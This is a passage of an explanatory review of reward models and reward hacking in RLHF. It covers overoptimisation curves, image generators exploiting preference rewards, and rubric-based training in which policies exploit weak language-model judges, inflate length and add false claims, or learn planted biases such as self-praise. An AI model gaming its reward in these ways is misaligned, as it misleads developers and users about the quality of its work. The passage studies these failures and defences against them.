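4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the recorded choice on the other pairs, and on additional pairs where several language models agreed.

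On 500 new pairs of stories, the 32-billion-parameter version of the reward model agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a seven-billion-parameter version with written reasons reached 64.5%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the written reasons, because this reward model also reads both stories together and learned from Gemini's analyses, whereas a Bradley-Terry model scores each story alone.

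The improvement carried over to writing. Li and colleagues trained two story generators that differed only in their reward model. People preferred the stories from the generator whose reward model wrote out reasons in 62.7% of comparisons. To assign rewards, the researchers picked one story from a group at random, compared every other story with it, and gave +1 to those judged better and −1 to those judged worse. Like human comparisons, these rewards discard the size of the difference.

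### Preferences as evidence of quality

Supporters of preference data can argue that nothing else gets closer to what people mean by good. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, when both summaries came from the trained policy, the reward model matched people's choices 62% of the time. ROUGE matched them about 50% of the time, and the probability under a language model did no better. People also preferred the policy's summaries to those the original posters had written, which would have been unlikely if the policy had only been trained to imitate the posters.

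Critics reply that a comparison records what looks good to a rater in the time available. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in remarks that Willison (2024) reposted, called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it predicts what raters tend to like rather than whether a response solves the problem. He also warned that a policy soon learns to exploit it. In the Atari experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, which is long enough to see whether a robot has fallen over. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the short clips contractors compared were too confusing in one game, where the system trained on human feedback never learned to pass the first level.

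The quality of preference data depends heavily on what raters look for and how carefully they look. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in an earlier summarisation project preferred summaries that copied heavily from the source, and that the resulting policy wrote summaries the labellers rated highly but the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their own labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their agreement with the researchers throughout.

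Labelling that carefully took thousands of hours for Stiennon and colleagues' training set, even though each summary had fewer than 48 tokens and a labeller could check it against a short post. Checking a report with thirty citations could take a day. A rater with ten minutes can judge whether the report is clear and looks well researched, but not whether its citations support its claims, so a reward model trained on that rater's choices cannot learn to judge that either.

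## What happens when a reward model is optimised hard

A reward model can predict most human choices correctly and still be bad at identifying the best output. Developers test it on ordinary pairs of outputs, but then use it to search for outputs with unusually high scores. Some of those outputs are very good, but others score highly because the reward model overrates them, and a harder search finds more of these.

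### How selection favours errors

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the true quality of responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. This reward model ranks 85% of random pairs correctly. But the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 2.80, of which 2.24 is true quality and 0.56 is error. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

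Errors of this kind make the score too optimistic, but selection still helps because the winner's true quality stays at 80% of its score however large $n$ becomes. Quality falls only if the errors are especially large among the highest scores. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw, such as an invented source, that lowers its true quality to −2, and the reward model scores every such response above all the others.

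| Responses sampled | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.34 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.20 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | −2.00 |

A test on random pairs would hardly detect this problem, because only one pair in 500 includes a flawed response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a real example of such an error. Its reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

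### The rise and fall of gold reward

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a six-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they treated as true quality. They called this score the gold reward. The experiment worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 served as a test set.
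2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other comparisons.
3. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold reward.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the optimised policy to the starting policy. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, and the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

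$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The two methods have separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ means faster early gains, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

$$D_{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

As an invented example, let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, so the gold reward is $d(1-0.25d)$.

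| Samples | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at 147 samples, but the first 16 provide 90% of the gain. The reward returns to zero at twice the value of $d$ at which it peaks. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the decline is slower, and the reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the value of $d$ at the peak. That formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, because it gives an infinite slope there.

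Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. They found that $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same divergence, although the researchers tried only two policy sizes.

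Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. The two methods looked more alike when their results were plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Gao and colleagues connect the two terms of their formulas to different kinds of error. Independent noise, as in the first example with 100 responses, slows the early gains and so lowers $\alpha$, but it cannot produce a decline. They attribute the decline, and most of $\beta$, to outputs unlike those in the comparisons, such as answers much longer than any in the proxy's training data.

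Using a gold model makes the experiment affordable but limits what it can show. The proxies learned from labels that matched the gold model's scores exactly, so the experiment leaves out the error that can arise when people's choices don't reflect what they want. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may make the same errors, which would not appear as a fall in gold reward.

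Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common conditions, the true reward in best-of-n sampling either moves in one direction or has a single turning point as n increases. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This makes every score wrong but does not harm selection, because the ranking stays the same.

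### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the results, but they had no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats of KL divergence from its starting point, the highest attainable gain grows roughly as

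$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

In this argument, optimisation is modelled as choosing the best of several random candidates. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ candidates is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. A budget of $K$ nats allows selection from about $e^K$ candidates, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and, in this model, provide no information about any others, so the gain also cannot be much more than that from choosing the best of $2M$.

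Real reward models can also learn features that help them judge new responses, which the theoretical model largely leaves out. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved at any level of selection.

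A curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward with error-free labels, and 95% to 96% when random errors flipped about a third of the labels. Curves based on $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, so returns clearly diminish very quickly. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ fitted almost as well with error-free labels and slightly better with noisy ones.

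If the formula holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$ from 6.9 to 13.8. This raises the ceiling by only about 41% (a factor of $\sqrt{2}$), and the policy would need twice the KL budget to reach it. The exact percentage is uncertain because a million is beyond the tested range and the fitted curves include an added constant. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. They have not yet tested the formula with human labels or by training a policy.

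Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, dispute the square-root law for KL divergence. They prove that the best possible policy gains exactly

$$\lambda\,[D_{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) + D_{KL}(\pi_0 \parallel \pi)]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the optimised one and $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty. This formula and the square-root law are compatible in one important case. If rewards under the starting policy follow a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For other distributions the true gain can be lower. Neither result guarantees that a policy trained on a flawed proxy will reach the limit.

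### Reward hacking in image generators

In image generation, the damage is often easy to see. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards and tracked eight metrics. One reward, HPS, predicted human preferences. Another, GDino, used an object detector to check whether the requested objects were present. A third, ORM, used a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matched its prompt.

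Each reward improved its own family of metrics and worsened others. Training on GDino or ORM raised the reward but lowered scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt, and its metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. HPS also produced oversaturated colours, while the other two rewards led to simple scenes built around one object.

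All the rewards also allowed structural artifacts, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether the rewards could detect such faults. The images in each pair had the same prompt, and only one contained an artifact. The table shows how often selected rewards scored the artifact-free image higher. Accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

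| Reward | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The eight existing rewards scored between 39% and 68%, while random guessing would score 50%. MANIQA usually preferred the image with the artifact, so training on it could encourage artifacts. GDino usually gave both images the same score, so training on it would do little to discourage artifacts. The last row is a reward that Hong and colleagues designed to address these failures.

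A conflict between rewards may appear only after the easy improvements have been made. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator only on CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt. After 200 steps, that score had risen by 3.4%, and two human preference scores had hardly changed. After 400 steps, it had risen by 7.3%, but the preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

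Ba and colleagues suspect that weak reward models are especially easy to exploit. In their tests, CLIP predicted only 60% of human choices, while the best reward model predicted 88%. A more accurate reward model can still be hacked, and two with similar accuracy can fail in different ways.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, built a reward model from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and compared it with the reward model HPSv3. Both learned from the same mixture of human comparisons. On HPSv3's own benchmark, DiT-Reward predicted 77.6% of choices and HPSv3 predicted 76.9%. The researchers then used each reward model to train a separate copy of the generator, and GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash graded each copy's images every 60 training steps.

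DiT-Reward's own score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and kept rising after the outside judges' scores peaked. Visible hacking appeared in both runs at around step 1,020, even though training included a KL penalty. Faces and objects became rigid and turned towards the viewer, invented details accumulated, and the images converged on a few styles. HPSv3 tended to exaggerate colour and contrast. DiT-Reward preserved the overall structure better but produced muted colours, faces that did not belong in the scene, and images that fitted their prompts less well.

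The judges gave higher overall scores to the generator trained with DiT-Reward at every checkpoint. On GPT-5's ten-point scale, it averaged 7.41 over the run, compared with 7.18 for the HPSv3 version and 7.29 for the untrained generator. By this measure, training on HPSv3 made the images slightly worse on average. Gemini-3-Flash instead scored the HPSv3 version slightly higher than the untrained generator, at 6.61 compared with 6.53. Both judges are proxies for human opinion, so the small differences matter less than the visible changes.

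### KL penalties

The usual defence is RLHF's penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy. The ideal penalised policy weights outputs by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Overrating an output by 0.5 therefore multiplies its weight by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and by 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between training on the proxy and training on the true reward grows with larger errors or a weaker penalty.

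The penalty restrains gains in real quality as well as the exploitation of errors. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of reward against distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

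Results for images are a little more favourable. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports scores for a generator trained only on PickScore. PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without a KL penalty and to 23.31 with one. On ImageReward, which was not used in training, the penalised version scored slightly higher (1.28 against 1.24). The penalty kept most of the gain in PickScore but lowered an aesthetic score from 6.15 to 5.92.

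A fixed penalty also discourages improvements that the starting policy would rarely produce. *GARDO* (2025) raises this objection after showing that a generator rewarded for legible text produced it but lost image quality. Centred reward distillation instead adapts the penalty during training, and the paper on it reports high rewards with fewer of the blank white backgrounds that reward hacking had produced.

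### Early stopping

Developers can also stop optimising before quality declines, if they have a measure of quality other than the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses responses with both proxy and true scores to calculate the best number of samples for best-of-n selection. This search is simple because, as they prove, the curve has at most one turning point. The number need not be exact if the peak is broad. In the invented example, any number of samples from 16 to 1,000 gives at least 90% of the maximum gain.

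Ba and colleagues object that early stopping avoids the collapse without removing its cause. The policy still cannot improve beyond the point where the reward model stops being reliable. Average quality can also mislead developers about when to stop. *CriticHack* (2026) found that a robot policy could complete more tasks and also choose the wrong object more often as training continued, so a developer who watched only the success rate would see no reason to stop.

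### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models so that one model's mistake has less influence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging $n$ reward models shrinks the gap between the resulting policy's reward and the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In practice, the benefit depends on how different the models' errors are. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the first example, averaging four models reduces it to 0.25 when their errors are independent. If half the variance comes from errors common to all the models, averaging four reduces it only to 0.40, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.35.

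Errors that reward models share cause failures. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models that differed only in fine-tuning and ensembles that also differed in pretraining. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, but several hacks survived. Coste and colleagues had earlier reported more optimistic results, but they used synthetic labels rather than human preferences.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar limit when several language models evaluated answers to school mathematics problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it still rose while the share of correct answers fell. This suggests the policy had found answers that misled most of the evaluators.

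Combining rewards that measure different qualities can help more, but the average may hide losses. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier improvements than training on either alone, but the oversaturated colours and artifacts remained. Ba and colleagues set a separate target for each prompt because the highest achievable score varies between prompts. People preferred the resulting images in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 48% of the images improved on both of two rewards, and 17% on all four.

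### Changing the reward

Developers can also correct the reward model as the policy changes, by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs. People can then mark down any flaw it has begun to exploit. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning, with a new reward model each time, would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d\ln k$, where $\beta$ comes from their formula. This calculation assumes that every round follows the same curve, which they did not test, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

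Some methods don't need new human labels. The paper that found the preference for apologies updates its reward model using the policy's internal activations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling without retraining the reward model. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains image generators on gradients from a version of the reward model that is less sensitive to small changes.

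Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward adds a penalty for one known fault, unrealistic artifacts in images. The reward is the probability that a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when prompted with the question of whether an image contains such artifacts. An automatic procedure improved the question's wording using about 200 labelled images. The table shows how adding this reward affected the larger, seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, with GPT-4o grading the images.

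| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPS alone made the images less realistic than the untrained model's, and adding ArtifactReward more than reversed the drop. Adding ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetic score, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. In the one-billion-parameter version, HPS alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and adding ArtifactReward raised it further to 0.576. Whether optimising a reward harms realism therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

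Someone must notice the fault before such a penalty can be added, and the policy can also exploit the penalty's errors. ArtifactReward still rated the image with the artifact as better in 39 of the 202 test pairs, so longer or stronger training could favour the artifacts it fails to detect.

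## Rubrics and language-model judges

Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward asks a model a single yes-or-no question. A rubric extends this to a list of weighted criteria. People or language models write the list in advance, often a separate one for each prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. Developers can read a rubric and change one line, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters.

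### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the judge's verdicts into a reward with the formula

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response earns those points by avoiding the faults.

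Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the judge reaches these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Holds? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to see a doctor | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends resting and raising the ankle | 3 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Tells the person to keep running | −4 | No | 4 |

The reward is 11/14, or 0.79, and it can be wrong for two reasons. The judge may misjudge a criterion. If the response recommends rest without mentioning raising the ankle, and the judge credits the second criterion anyway, the reward rises to 1. The rubric may also lack a criterion it needs. If the response adds that every sprain heals within three days, which is false, the reward stays at 0.79 because no criterion covers healing time.

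HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, treats penalties differently, subtracting them and dividing by the sum of the positive weights alone. The same response would score 7/10, or 0.70. For any one prompt, the two scores differ only by a fixed shift and scale. GRPO standardises rewards within each group of responses, so training on either score would have the same effect.

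### Gains in medicine, science and fiction

Training on rubric rewards can raise a model's scores on rubrics it never trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts with machine-written rubrics. The model's score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, as judged by the open model GPT-OSS-120B, rose from 0.214 to 0.316. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the easier HealthBench conversations and raised its score on the harder ones from 0.16 to as much as 0.34.

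Even a weak judge can produce some improvement. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead, the average reward on test prompts, as scored by a panel of three stronger models, still rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.36 in science.

Fiction is harder to grade, because a criterion such as a clear plot leaves a lot to taste. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had a model learn from its own judgements of its stories:

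1. The model writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories on one criterion. Each story's score is the share of comparisons it wins.
3. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

The schedule is based on a preliminary test in which models trained on a single criterion kept improving on it, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

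Three professional annotators preferred stories from the trained four-billion-parameter model to those from the original model in 70.5% of comparisons. The next table shows the separate effects of comparing responses in pairs and of adding criteria gradually. GPT-5.2 judged the stories, and the last column gives the improvement on HealthBench.

| Criteria | Scoring | Fiction wins | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
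| All at once | Separate scores | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| All at once | Pairs | 69.6% | – |
| Gradual | Separate scores | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Gradual | Pairs | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the gain in fiction, while the gradual schedule accounts for most of it in medicine. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can check medical criteria one response at a time, so comparing responses adds little. The order of the criteria may also matter, since the win rate on a second fiction benchmark ranged from 51% to 72% with three other orders.

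The method assumes that judging a story is easier than writing one. To test this assumption, the researchers had a model write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and select the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the selected story with the model's single attempts. The selected stories won more than half the time even when the model chose between only two, and the advantage grew with more stories and with a larger model.

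This result shows that the model can recognise some of its better stories, at least as judged by GPT-5.2. It does not show that judging is easier than writing, because a judge only slightly better than chance would also pass the test. The annotators' preference is better evidence that a model's own judgements can improve its writing.

### Misjudged criteria

In their main experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of the reward gained in training is real. They trained the same model with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, also graded the responses. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

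Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They measured the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 8, the rejected share is 40%.

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
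|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria, and the untrained model met only about a quarter of them, so roughly a third of the judge's credits were already wrong. The starting figure of 39% is therefore not a sign of hacking. The rise to 65% is better evidence of hacking, though some of it may reflect slower progress, because when a policy makes fewer real gains, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of any new credit.

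Other evidence suggests the policy was also exploiting the judge. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in rejected credit. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

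They also used GPT-5.4 to describe what went wrong in 53,447 cases and grouped the descriptions:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge inferred something that the response had not stated.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim required.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Better judges therefore seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

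The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, the panel members had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 79 to 81 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. By this measure the strong judge was as accurate as the panel members, so some of the 15–28% of credit that the panel rejected may have been correct. Requiring all three members to agree reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

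### Missing criteria

A more accurate judge cannot penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by comparing the original model with the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The panel judged the same pairs of responses with and without the rubric.

On the 432 prompts where both methods produced a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 82%. These figures come from the paper's table of counts, and its text gives slightly lower ones. The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground:

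| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics largely explain this pattern. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or forbidden content carried 8.6%, and none of the training rubrics used negative weights. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, but they met a slightly smaller share of the second kind. They also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims.

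It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. A model can therefore gain points by adding plausible statements, each of which is another chance for error. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain the model with more balanced rubrics.

Judges grading without the rubric were also instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This probably lowered the trained model's overall rating, but it does not explain why the same judges, who rated completeness separately, found the trained model less accurate and less relevant.

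The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench conversations, where errors and forbidden content make up 22.5% of the rubrics' weight. The trained model's overall rating without the rubric was 0.24 points lower than the original's, compared with 1.02 points lower in the main test. A better judge also helps with quality, though it cannot supply missing criteria. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, overall ratings in medicine fell less than half as much as they did with GPT-4o-mini.

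### The case for cheap judges

Plesner and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about judge errors. They screened 52 language models as judges, selected 12 and used them to train models with up to eight billion parameters on medical, financial and legal questions. Three expensive models graded the trained models with the same kinds of rubric. The table shows selected results for Qwen3-8B on a mix of easier and harder HealthBench conversations. F1 measures each judge's agreement with the three expensive models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

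| Training judge | F1 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.33 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |

Agreement with expensive models was therefore a poor way to choose the best training judge. Gemma 4 26B costs about $0.45 per 1,000 graded responses, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the more careful setup used for evaluation. Grading a run of 96,000 responses would cost about $43 with Gemma and about $12,800 with Opus. Across all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma scored an average of one percentage point lower than those trained with the best judge available. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, so another project might not do as well with it.

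The table also shows that training does not tolerate every erroneous reward. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B had the same F1, but one led to a large gain and the other to a collapse. The collapse occurred with all three policy sizes, so it was probably not an unlucky run. Plesner and colleagues could not explain it. In another case, a small policy was trained with LFM2 24B, and its responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

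The two papers are less contradictory than they seem. A cheap judge is not necessarily weak, and Plesner and colleagues' 12 judges include GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Plesner and colleagues also trained on far fewer responses, about 96,000 in their HealthBench runs compared with about a million in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. In those medical runs, the HealthBench score with the weak judge peaked only after roughly 400,000 responses. These totals are only roughly comparable because the models and settings differ, but Plesner and colleagues' runs may have ended before serious hacking began.

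Plesner and colleagues also scored their policies only with rubrics, which cannot reveal missing criteria. On the financial and legal questions, average responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, and many were cut off. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the added length was useful detail or reward hacking.

### Random and exploitable errors

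The kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose a program's tests return a reward $r$ of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a random fault reverses the result with probability $e$. The expected reward is then

$$e + (1-2e)\,r$$

With $e = 0.2$, a working program still earns more on average than a broken one, 0.8 compared with 0.2, though the difference is smaller than it would be without errors. The errors don't depend on what the policy writes, so it can't increase its reward by causing them. Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind, in which random errors in up to 20% of test results lowered coding scores by only about one point.

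Language-model judges also make errors that depend on the response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. They isolated the effect of bias by introducing it deliberately. One judge graded each response against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A response worth 0.4 with self-praise could score 0.9 and beat a response worth 0.8 without it.

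Qwen3-4B was trained with four planted biases on two datasets. The table shows the results for instruction following, where the model scored 31.7 on a separate test before this training.

| Rewarded feature | Hacking begins | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| A set format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

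An odds ratio above 1 means that, early in training, the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. In this table, the policy exploited a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good work, presumably because training reinforced the feature along with the good work.

The policy did not exploit the bias in two of the eight runs, one rewarding blessings in instruction following and the other a set format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced these features in those settings and so had little chance to discover the bonus. An error in the reward is therefore dangerous only if the policy can find and reproduce it. The bonus of 0.5 is also large, and the biases of real judges may be weaker and take longer to exploit.

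Agreement rates predict training results poorly because they count random and exploitable errors alike. The distinction between these errors probably explains only part of the difference between Mahmoud and colleagues' results and Plesner and colleagues' results. Both groups used real judges, whose errors are partly systematic, and nobody measured how many of the errors in Plesner and colleagues' experiments were exploitable. The shorter training and the reliance on rubric scores are at least equally plausible explanations.

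### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise a response could score higher just because its criteria were easier. If the judge ignored the first criterion in the ankle example, the reward would be 6/9, or 0.67.

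They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the source of the gold reward. On science questions from a different source, the gold reward late in training averaged 50.4 without dropout and 57.4 with half the criteria removed. On hard medical questions, it rose from 28.2 to 30.1.

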